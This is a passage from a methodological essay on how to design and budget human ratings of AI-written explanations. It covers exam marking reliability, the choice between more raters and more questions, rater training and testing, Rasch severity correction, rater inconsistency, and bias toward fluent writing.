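Agreement between raters would not have shown this, as in the invented example with systems and questions. The four components that involve students sum to 0.939, so two raters' scores for the same task would correlate at about (0.298 + 0.493) / 0.939 = 0.84. Yet the coefficient for ranking students by one rater's score on one task is only 0.298 / 0.939 = 0.32. The college essays had almost the same coefficient, 0.31, but more readers would have helped there, whereas the science test needed more tasks.

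### What counts as a task

For an auditor who compares AI systems, each question is a task, as in the pilot. One system may explain the canoe problem well and a chemistry problem badly, while another does the opposite. The auditor would learn nothing about the chemistry explanations by having more people read the canoe ones. Rewriting the canoe problem with an anchor and a rowing boat would probably add less information than a new topic would, since a system that fails one version is likely to fail the other. The pilot has to estimate how large this component is for AI systems, because the California figure comes from schoolchildren.

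More questions don't help someone who needs a reliable score for one particular explanation, for instance to decide whether to show it to users.

### The limit set by a single rater

One rater could do so well in California because the raters put the students in much the same order. Other rating schemes may not be so lucky. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had AI raters score answers from 42 systems. If one rater scores everything, then however many questions there are, the coefficient for comparing systems cannot exceed

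σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sr))

where σ²(s) is the variance between systems and σ²(sr) comes from raters ordering the systems differently. On questions from MT-Bench, a common test for chatbots, this limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine AI raters, and it would have taken 25 raters to reach 0.80 with 30 questions. When Anand counted only the six current models as acceptable raters, the limit was just under 0.80 and five raters were enough. The sizes of these components may be quite different for people, but the algebra is the same for a person who is partial to one system's style.

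Asking the same rater again doesn't remove this limit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, averaging repeated scores from one AI rater made them more consistent, but on three of four sets of English essays the averages were still less accurate than a second trained person's scores.

### Seed items and the definitive grade

Large exam systems have to monitor raters while they work, because most answers get only one mark. Exam boards in England do this mainly with seed items. Before marking starts, senior examiners select some answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these answers, unlabeled, into the examiners' work, typically as about 5% of it. Examiners whose marks are close enough to the definitive ones carry on. The board may give the others guidance or retraining, or stop them from marking.

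The records also show that marking is less consistent on questions worth more marks. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) analysed them for Ofqual, the exams regulator, and found that across subjects the typical error grew roughly in proportion to the marks available for a question. In physics, where most questions are worth six marks or fewer, about 95% of the marks given to seed items in 2015 matched the definitive mark exactly. Ten 6-mark questions should therefore produce only about a third as much error as one 60-mark question, if the errors are independent. That is fairly plausible in England, where boards usually distribute a candidate's answers question by question. It is less plausible when one person scores the same AI explanation on ten small criteria, because a single misunderstanding could affect all ten scores.

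Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update to *Marking consistency metrics* covers the summer exams of 2017 and about 16 million marks. It estimates how likely candidates were to receive the definitive grade, the one they would get if every answer received its definitive mark. For each total mark, the researchers calculated the chance that marking error would push the candidate across a grade boundary, then averaged over the marks candidates actually got. The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of getting that grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

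The number of ratings an auditor needs depends on the width of the bands they sort systems into, as well as the quality of the ratings. Many narrow bands require more ratings than a few wide ones, because a small error is more likely to put a system in the wrong band. In exam marking, for example, an error of three marks is more likely to change a grade that spans five marks than one that spans twenty.

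Ofqual argues in response to the low figures that an answer may have more than one legitimate mark, so comparing examiners with a single definitive mark is a strict test. Counting other legitimate marks as correct would make the probabilities somewhat higher, but these data cannot show how much higher because the boards record only one definitive mark per seed item. The argument is reasonable for essays, since two competent examiners may weigh style and accuracy differently, but the candidate's grade still depends on who marked the essay. Two different scores for the clarity of an AI explanation may also both be defensible. If a system passes with one and fails with the other, the auditor still needs more raters or a more precise definition of clarity. Ofqual's argument doesn't apply to the false step in the canoe rationale, because a rater who judges that step to be true is wrong.

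Seed items also have weaknesses. The researchers point out that a board could improve its figures by choosing answers that are easy to mark. Some examiners may remember a seed item. The definitive mark can also be wrong.

### One senior examiner or several junior ones

Seed items also let researchers compare a senior examiner with a group of junior ones. One comparison covered 724 papers from one exam board between 2015 and 2018, with each seed script marked by at least five junior examiners. The definitive marks, usually set by the senior examiner, had an average correlation of 0.761 with the candidates' results in other exams, compared with 0.778 for the average of the junior examiners' marks. The difference was tiny in science and mathematics and larger in subjects such as the humanities, where the correlations were 0.744 for the definitive marks and 0.771 for the junior average. A single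 junior examiner did noticeably worse than the senior one, two did almost as well, and three or more did better.

If raters of AI explanations were like these examiners, an expert who cost more than about three times as much as a junior rater would be poor value. But the junior examiners were trained professionals who knew the subject, and their errors largely cancelled out. The undergraduates in the canoe example mostly make the same error, so no number of them could replace a physics teacher. Results in other exams are also an imperfect standard for judging examiners. If the junior examiners all slightly overrated good prose, the correlation with those results could even rise, because good prose helps a candidate in many subjects.

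### How many ratings per item AI evaluations need

Evaluations of AI systems commonly use three to five ratings per item. Recent studies reach different conclusions about whether to add items or ratings per item, mostly because they measure different things.

*Don't Label Twice* proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one label for each of many items, even if the labels are noisy, instead of having several people vote on fewer items.

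Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, often favour adding raters per item over adding items. They simulated one model whose ratings followed the same distribution as people's and another whose ratings were slightly distorted, then tested how much data it took to tell them apart. When they measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average on each item, they needed at least 25 raters per item with 1,000 items. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters.

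Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, also found that the best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the measure. For a set of social media comments labeled as toxic or not, comparing majority votes took 2,500 ratings with one rater per comment, while comparing the full distribution of opinions on each comment took 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment. In general, about 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to judging a restaurant, where 1,000 people could try one meal each or 20 people could try the same 50 dishes.

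An auditor who only needs the average score for a system's explanations should usually spread the ratings over many questions. More raters per explanation make sense if the score of each explanation matters, or if the auditor wants to know how much people disagree about it. The simulations used ratings of things like toxicity, where differences of opinion are part of what the researchers want to measure, so they don't show that it takes more than 10 people to find a false step in a physics solution.

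Many of these estimates also treat every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this in the toxicity data, where the same raters had labeled batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when they compared majority votes, and from 500 to 1,000 when they compared average ratings. This correction requires a record of which rater gave each score, which many public datasets lack.

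### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose an auditor can afford 30 ratings per system, and that the California components apply to the systems and their questions. If every rater scores every explanation, the budget can be split in these ways:

| Questions | Raters | Coefficient for comparison | Coefficient for a fixed standard | Coefficient for comparison if raters favour different systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
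| 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

With the real components, a single rater and 30 questions would be best. The last column replaces the 0.000 for students × raters with an invented value of 0.10, which makes two or three raters best. The auditor can do better by giving different questions to different raters, as long as the same person scores all the systems on any one question. Ten raters who take three questions each would reach 0.90, because one rater's preference for a particular system would have little effect on the result. Spreading the work also helps with a pass or fail decision, where the raters' severity matters.

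So far the questions have cost nothing, but a hard question with a carefully checked answer can be expensive. Let c_r be the cost of one rating and c_t the cost of adding a question, divided by the number of systems that will answer it. If raters don't favour different systems, the best number of raters per explanation for comparing systems is roughly

√[ (σ²(str) / σ²(st)) × (c_t / c_r) ]

where σ²(st) is the component for systems × questions and σ²(str) is the residual. With the California values this is 0.55 × √(c_t / c_r). Because the number of raters has to be a whole number, a second rater per explanation pays off only when a question costs more than about 2 × 0.493 / 0.148 = 6.7 times as much as a rating.

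The whole procedure then goes as follows.

1. Decide whether the conclusion will be about single explanations or about systems. For single explanations, work out the number of raters from the pilot and divide the budget by it. With 900 ratings and readers like those of Diederich and colleagues, this means nine raters for each of 100 explanations.
2. For systems, run a crossed pilot with several systems, questions and raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which applies the same method to AI raters, advises varying in the pilot whatever will vary in real use. It also recommends using the results as a diagnosis instead of a mechanical rule.
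3. Choose the smallest difference between two systems that would matter. An observed difference stands out from the noise, at the usual 95% level, if it is larger than about 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), where σ²(δ) is the relative error.
4. Use the cost formula to set the number of raters per explanation, and add questions until this threshold is low enough. If the pilot shows that raters favour different systems, divide the questions among more people.

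Anand prefers the threshold in step 3 to a coefficient because it doesn't depend on the variance between systems, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. The threshold also shows how easily people overinterpret small gains. On a scale from 0 to 5, the thresholds for four sets of questions ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement in a sample of published results was 0.28 points.

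Suppose a difference of half a point on the 0-to-4 scale would matter. Relative error must then be no more than 0.0325. With the California components, one rater per explanation would need (0.493 + 0.148) / 0.0325, or 20 questions. Two raters per explanation would need 18 questions and 36 ratings per system, so the second rater saves only two questions.

Twenty questions are still too few for an auditor to reliably detect a real difference of half a point. Because of noise, the observed difference would fall below the threshold about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the requirement to 41 questions. With the original budget of 30 ratings, the smallest real difference the auditor could detect 80% of the time is about 0.58 points. The auditor can either pay for 11 more questions or accept a slightly coarser comparison.

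Once the scheme is running, the auditor can update these numbers by having a second person score a random sample of explanations. Different pairs of raters will have scored different explanations, so the data will be neither fully crossed nor nested. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to estimate variance components from UK exam data with the same structure.

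## Choosing, training and correcting raters

The number of ratings a scheme needs depends partly on who gives them. A designer can hire experts, train the raters, test them before they start, monitor them at work and adjust their scores afterwards. These measures reduce different errors. Training, for example, tends to make each rater more consistent but often leaves some raters harsher than others. Adjusting the scores statistically can partly correct for that difference.

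### Experts and laypeople

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), had 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople rate explanations of computer predictions about loans and diabetes. Each of 20 user questions came with two answers. A dialogue system had put one together from templates, and a language model had written the other from the same information. These were the average scores for factual correctness, out of 5:

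| Raters | Template text | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts judged the AI-written text less accurate than the template text. Laypeople judged it slightly more accurate, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Both groups rated the AI-written text higher for coherence, plausibility and usefulness.

Experts and laypeople gave the AI-written text almost the same score for correctness, but they disagreed about the template text, which the researchers admit was sometimes technical and unpolished. Laypeople seem to have marked the templates down for dull writing. The language model sometimes misread a chart when explaining which inputs had mattered most, and experts gave the AI-written text only 2.35 on these explanations. Laypeople gave it 3.29, which was lower than their score for the templates, but they still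 tended to prefer the AI-written text overall.

This is weak evidence. Agreement on factual correctness was close to zero within both groups, even among the three raters in each group who agreed most with one another. The significance tests also treated about 125 ratings of each kind of text as independent, although they came from a handful of experts.

The larger studies mostly concern text other than explanations. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers and AI models. When the models had only been prompted to imitate an author, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers favoured the AI's for quality. Agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

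This expertise may not last. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between experts and laypeople in judging quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after the models were fine-tuned on an author's books. The researchers suspect that experts had been recognizing AI text by its clichés and awkward phrasing, which fine-tuning removed. Physics teachers could lose their ability to spot bad explanations in the same way if they rely on style instead of working through the physics.

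Averaging ratings from more laypeople would bring the result closer to expert ratings only to the extent that the laypeople's errors were random. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports ratings of emotional support from chatbots. On a scale called "Soothe", agreement was 0.80 between two experts and 0.27 between pairs of laypeople. Using the formulas from the pilot, about 11 laypeople would be as reliable as one expert, but only in the sense that their average would be close to the average of another 11 laypeople. The lay averages in the study agreed with the expert averages at 0.53.

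Laypeople have had trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. The ten laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) rated all three AI models favourably, with little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), readers rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid as answers from doctors.

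However, lower scores from experts don't prove that they are better judges. In *Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance*, nine students gave AI explanations a median of 5 and three teachers gave them a median of 4. The teachers may have just been harsher. Their lower scores would be evidence of better judgment only if they had marked down flawed explanations more than sound ones.

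Experts agree most when there is a settled right answer and a detailed rubric. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), two experts graded AI-written hints for logic proofs and reached weighted kappas of 0.79 to 0.92.

A good mark scheme can also make credentials less important. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers and 181 undergraduates on a school English exam. The groups were equally accurate overall. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates but no more consistent than trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark, but surface features such as the number of marks did not predict which ones. A designer could therefore test several kinds of rater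 in the pilot before paying for the most qualified.

### Training on marked examples

A common form of training, frame-of-reference training, gives raters a shared standard. The trainer defines each criterion and shows examples at different levels. The raters then score practice items, and the trainer explains why each deserves its agreed score. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of such studies, found that it improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others. But in Maniar's randomized trial with 47 surgeons, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, training had no significant effect, although the trends were positive.

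Research on examiners separates the effect training might have on a rater's consistency from its effect on severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters score essays before and after training. According to a 2005 review of marking research by Meadows and Billington, this study and several others found that training made raters more self-consistent but could not make them all score identically. The review also describes Lumley and McNamara's finding that trained raters of spoken English still differed substantially in severity.

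These differences in severity can last. Eckes cites a study in which they persisted for three years, and *Tools for the trade* cites another in which retraining did not change how severe examiners were. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, eleven teachers became more consistent after training, but their differences in severity grew. However, in *Re-training writing raters online* (2007), both online and face-to-face sessions brought raters' severity closer together.

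Some of the benefit attributed to training may come from the written materials. Meadows and Billington describe an experiment by Baird, Greatorex and Bell in which, before marking, examiners attended a hierarchical meeting, a consensus meeting or no meeting. The three groups marked equally reliably, perhaps because they had a clear mark scheme and years of experience with similar papers. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scored with normal severity and consistency before they were trained or saw the rubric, apparently because they had example responses to compare with. Training then improved their agreement with one another and with the reference scores.

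Reference scores for AI explanations need particular care. If the answer key is wrong, as some of the physics answers that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed were, training will teach raters to repeat the error and agree on it. The examples should also include explanations that reach the right answer despite a false step, because otherwise raters may learn to score only the answer.

More practice can't make up for unclear criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers still interpreted the criteria differently after three rounds. If raters in a pilot also disagree about what the criteria mean, the designer should probably rewrite them before adding more rounds.

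### A qualifying test

Testing raters before they start work is often more informative than checking their degrees or training certificates. Testing matters most for crowd workers, whose work varies widely in quality. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labeled texts from 14 research papers, and their agreement with three other human coders averaged only 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha.

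One way to build a test for raters is to pick items on which almost everyone agrees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did this for a text-labeling task, using items on which, for example, 13 or 14 of 15 people had chosen the same label. This is a reasonable way to check whether someone has understood the instructions, but a poor way to check whether they can find mistakes. Of 15 undergraduates asked about the canoe, around 12 would get the answer wrong, and a test that used the majority's answer as its key would fail the three or so who got it right. A test of whether raters can find mistakes needs answers that someone has checked independently.

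A short test also rejects many good raters. Suppose a designer asks raters whether each of ten explanations contains a false step, and requires at least eight right answers. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, but someone who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance. With 30 explanations and a pass mark of 21, the guesser's chance falls to 2% and the good rater's rises to 94%. About half the explanations should be sound, so that a rater who says every explanation contains a false step doesn't pass.

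### Monitoring raters at work

A rater who passes the test may later get tired or careless. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes how exam boards compare examiners' marks with a senior examiner's near the start of marking. Seed items extend this check through the rest of the work.

A second person can also re-score some of the explanations, and it matters whether that person sees the first score. Meadows and Billington quote a 1979 warning by Murphy that visible marks and comments are likely to influence a re-marker considerably. Massey and Foulkes replied that independence is not valuable for its own sake, since one examiner may have noticed something that the other missed. Both points hold for AI explanations. The second rater should work blind if the aim is to measure reliability, but seeing the first rater's comments, such as a note that step 4 is false,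 helps if the aim is to settle on the best score.

The designer should decide the grounds for removing a rater before seeing how removal affects the result. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team managed the 46 annotators and could remove people only for reasons that had nothing to do with the methods under test, for example if they disagreed too often with the rest or didn't pass attention checks. It removed just one, and putting that person's 14 reviews back changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

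Low agreement is still a risky reason to remove a rater, because the rater who disagrees may be right. The only physics teacher in a group of undergraduates, for example, will disagree with the others about the canoe rationale. Before dropping a rater for low agreement, a designer can check the rater's accuracy on items with verified answers.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can correct for rater severity when different raters score different explanations. The version most used for raters is the many-facet Rasch model. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) presented it in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* as an extension of an older model that covered only test takers' ability and question difficulty.

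Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(P(n,i,j,k) / P(n,i,j,k−1)) = θ(n) − δ(i) − ρ(j) − τ(j,k)

P(n,i,j,k) is the probability that rater j gives explanation n a score of k on criterion i. The left side compares this with the probability of the next lower score, for example a 4 against a 3. The terms on the right are:

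- θ(n), the quality of explanation n, after allowing for who scored it and on which criteria
- δ(i), how hard it is to score well on criterion i
- ρ(j), the severity of rater j, which is higher for a harsher rater
- τ(j,k), the threshold that rater j applies between scores k−1 and k

All four are measured in the same unit, the logit. Suppose the right side is 0.5 for an average rater judging a certain explanation. If that rater gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 62%. For a rater one logit more severe, the right side is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

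The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. A rater who prefers middle scores has thresholds that are far apart, so an explanation has to be exceptionally good to get a 5 and exceptionally bad to get a 1. A simpler version uses the same thresholds for all raters and needs less data. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this version to human ratings of summaries.

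Thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. They should rise from one score to the next, and if they don't, raters aren't using the categories as intended. *Rating the Raters* mentions a hate speech question about genocide that originally had five answers. The dataset's creators reduced them to two after finding that the thresholds for human raters were out of order.

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary in severity as a group. The Rasch model also estimates each rater's own severity, which makes it possible to give that rater feedback or adjust the scores they gave. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* compares the two methods for people who grade aircrews.

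### Why raters must overlap

If every rater scores every explanation on every criterion, each rater's severity affects all the explanations equally, so correcting for it doesn't change their order. The correction matters when different explanations have different sets of raters, and then it works only if the raters have scored some of the same explanations.

Suppose two raters score only system A's explanations and two others score only system B's. If the quality of every explanation from A and the severity of A's two raters were both 1 higher, quality minus severity (θ − ρ) would be unchanged for every rating, and the model would predict the same scores. No amount of such data can therefore show whether A is better and had harsher raters. Having some people score explanations from both systems fixes the problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item, as well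 as overlap between groups of raters.

Correcting for a difference in severity between two raters helps only if both have scored enough of the same explanations. In the invented pilot, the variance component for severity was 0.10 and the residual was 0.60, so the difference in severity between two raters has a variance of 0.20. If a designer estimates that difference from m shared explanations, the error variance of the estimate is 2 × 0.60 / m. With six shared explanations this is also 0.20, so subtracting the estimated difference would add as much error as it removed. With 60 it is 0.02, so the correction would add only a tenth as much error as it removed.

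### A reanalysis of OpenAI's summarization data

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for an early experiment in training models on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI systems but also human writers and a rule that copied the article's first three sentences.

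When two people rated the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because the raters gave so many 7s, and on accuracy the two scores were identical 68.5% of the time. A few raters were consistently lenient and a few consistently severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

Before the correction, T5, a model trained without human feedback, had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

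That explanation doesn't fit the data very well. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's scores by roughly the same amount. Perhaps some raters were harsh on particular systems, or the incomplete sets of ratings mattered more than they seem to. The way the model was fitted could also have contributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed each system separately after they could not estimate a joint model, and separate analyses can be compared only if their zero points match. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

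Even a perfectly fitted model could not show that the new order is closer to the truth, because it measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. Like the pilot, it cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, such as generosity or a preference for fluent text.

The correction can even make accurate scores worse. Suppose undergraduates give ten flawed explanations a 4 and a physics teacher gives them a 2. The model then estimates that the teacher is very severe. If the teacher alone gives another flawed explanation a 2, the correction raises that score to about 4. Deciding who was right requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as a checked list of the false steps or, for the summaries, a count of statements that contradict the article.

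### Raters who disagree with themselves

The Rasch model assumes that a rater's severity is stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have stable views at all. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training a model on human ratings. They propose four tests of consistency:

- **Time.** The rater gives the same item a similar score on another occasion.
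- **Wording.** The rater gives similar scores to items that mean the same thing.
- **Order.** The rater's preference doesn't depend on which option comes first.
- **Related items.** The rater takes a consistent position on different items that raise the same issue.

They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that meant much the same. When a person rated two PluriHarms requests with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

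In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters saw more harm than the less consistent half, and their mean ratings differed by about 13 points. The study reports this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the mean by nearer 7 points compared with keeping everyone.

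It isn't clear that the filtered ratings are better. A rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may partly select harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the models trained on the ratings. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a designer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a certain type of person.

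Experienced raters can also be inconsistent. Meadows and Billington cite a 1930 study by Eells in which 61 teachers marked the same essays twice, eleven weeks apart. The average correlation between their first and second marks was 0.37.

If raters score some explanations twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance due to raters' own inconsistency, provided that they haven't become harsher or more lenient overall. If inconsistency accounted for 0.45 of the 0.60 residual variance in the invented pilot, at most 0.15 would come from lasting differences of opinion about particular explanations.

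### When disagreement is legitimate

The case against filtering is that people can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training on the majority's choice treats the other answer as a mistake.

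Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to questions on which cultural or religious background might matter. Three raters saw each question, and each could accept any number of its three answers. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two of the three raters accepted at least two of the same answers. Choosing only one best answer to each of these questions would discard others that the raters also accepted.

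The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical considerations.

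Readers may also value different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared ratings of stories written by people and AI models, and found that one group of readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to expressive style and the development of themes. Readers with different priorities can give the same story opposite scores even if each rates consistently.

Raters can pass a consistency test without agreeing with one another. When a question is repeated, a rater who always answers 1957 passes, and so does one who always answers 1963. A rater who switches between the two for no apparent reason fails, and keeping that rater's answers does little to preserve a point of view. A fair test would allow for raters who accept both years, because they may pick either one when forced to choose.

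Consistency doesn't make a disagreement legitimate, because people can repeat the same mistake, as the undergraduates probably would with the canoe. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters can be consistent while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. A repeat test won't detect this, but interviewing a few raters might, and the remedy is to reword the criterion.

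When raters consistently disagree about an AI explanation, the right response depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether a step is true, somebody should check the step. If they disagree about whether the explanation is clear, different readers may need different explanations, and an average rating of 3 could hide the fact that half of them found it excellent and the other half couldn't follow it.

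## Testing whether raters reward fluent writing

Raters may agree closely because they all like fluent writing, and averaging more scores doesn't remove a preference they share. A designer can measure this preference by changing a text's presentation but not its content and comparing the scores. Researchers have run experiments like this on student essays for about a century.

### Handwriting, spelling and grammar

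In a 1927 experiment, teachers scored four average compositions by high school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later they scored the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. The neater copies came out about 9 points ahead. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 later papers. These are the average effects on a paper's score, in standard deviations:

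| Change to the paper | Experiments | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

The overall effect for handwriting was −0.76. In most of the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, researchers had asked scorers to rate content, so the scorers were penalizing flaws they should have ignored.

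Many of these experiments used different versions of a single composition. In those experiments, the standard deviation measures how much scorers disagreed about one text. An effect of 0.5 is therefore half the usual disagreement among scorers, not half the usual gap between students, which could be larger or smaller.

Neater presentation doesn't always raise scores. When researchers typed out handwritten papers with all their errors, scorers marked the typed copies lower, perhaps because people expect typed work to be more polished.

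AI models rarely misspell words, so these numbers are a poor guide to how raters treat AI explanations. Researchers can still use the same experimental method by varying length, confidence and formatting instead of handwriting.

### A well-written essay that missed the question

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested how style and content affect grades. Over 300 education and business students graded an essay on economic globalization out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 points to writing mechanics. Some received a well-written essay that didn't fully answer the question. The others received a full answer to which the researchers had added 20 errors of structure, spelling and grammar.

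| Raters | Rubric | Well written, missed the question | Full answer with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | No | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students | Yes | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students | No | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students | Yes | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Education students preferred the well-written essay that missed the question, with or without the rubric. Business students preferred the essay that fully answered the question when they had no rubric, and scored the two about the same when they had one. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that mechanics strongly influenced the raters, but this fits the education students much better than the business students. In both groups, the rubric raised the well-written essay's score relative to the other's, although its purpose was to direct attention to content.

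The well-written essay cited no sources, but raters gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citing them. The full answer, which did cite sources, averaged 9.3. The credit for absent citations looks like a halo effect. These averages cover 467 ratings, but the four groups in the table include only 336, so the averages describe a somewhat different set of raters.

The design can't separate the effect of style from the effect of content. The 6.8-point gap among education students without a rubric is the points raters gave for clean writing minus the points they gave for a full answer. They could have given 6.8 points for style and none for content, or 26.8 for style and 20 for content. The first possibility would be alarming, while in the second the raters noticed the missing answer but still gave style more weight.

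Rezaei and Lovorn acknowledge that they created an extreme case, since people who know a subject usually write about it better. Almost none of the raters had trained with this rubric. The study also used only one essay of each kind, and each rater graded only one of them, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the gap.

### Edited papers and long essays

*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) reports a more realistic experiment, which used 30 papers by economics PhD students. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper.

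The writing experts rated the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations better written. The economists rated the academic quality of the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, from a base of 59% for the originals. The benefit seemed larger for papers that were badly written originally, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

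The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so some of the improvement may have come from being able to find the main result in time. Someone working through a queue of AI explanations has similarly little time for each one.

Length is harder to study, because longer essays often do contain more. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues analysed 2,389 English essays by students in Germany and Switzerland in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020). They measured the students' English through grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing. Trained raters gave longer essays higher scores than these measures predicted, and length explained an additional 24% of the variation in scores.

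Fleckenstein and colleagues then gave 84 trainee teachers a selection of essays in which length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. The trainees scored the shorter essays higher. Among the weak essays, the short ones averaged 2.3 and the long ones 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 5.

It isn't clear which group was biased. If the trained raters overrated length, a long essay they scored 2 was worse than a short one they scored 2, and the trainees were right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that trainees would be less biased than trained raters. But the experiment can't settle this, because it uses the trained raters' scores as its standard of quality.

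### When clear writing is a real merit

Feld and colleagues argue that writing is part of a paper's quality, because good writing makes ideas easier to understand, so they don't treat their result as evidence of bias. Writing is part of an AI explanation's quality for the same reason. If the canoe rationale had been a single tangled sentence, even a physics teacher might have missed the false step.

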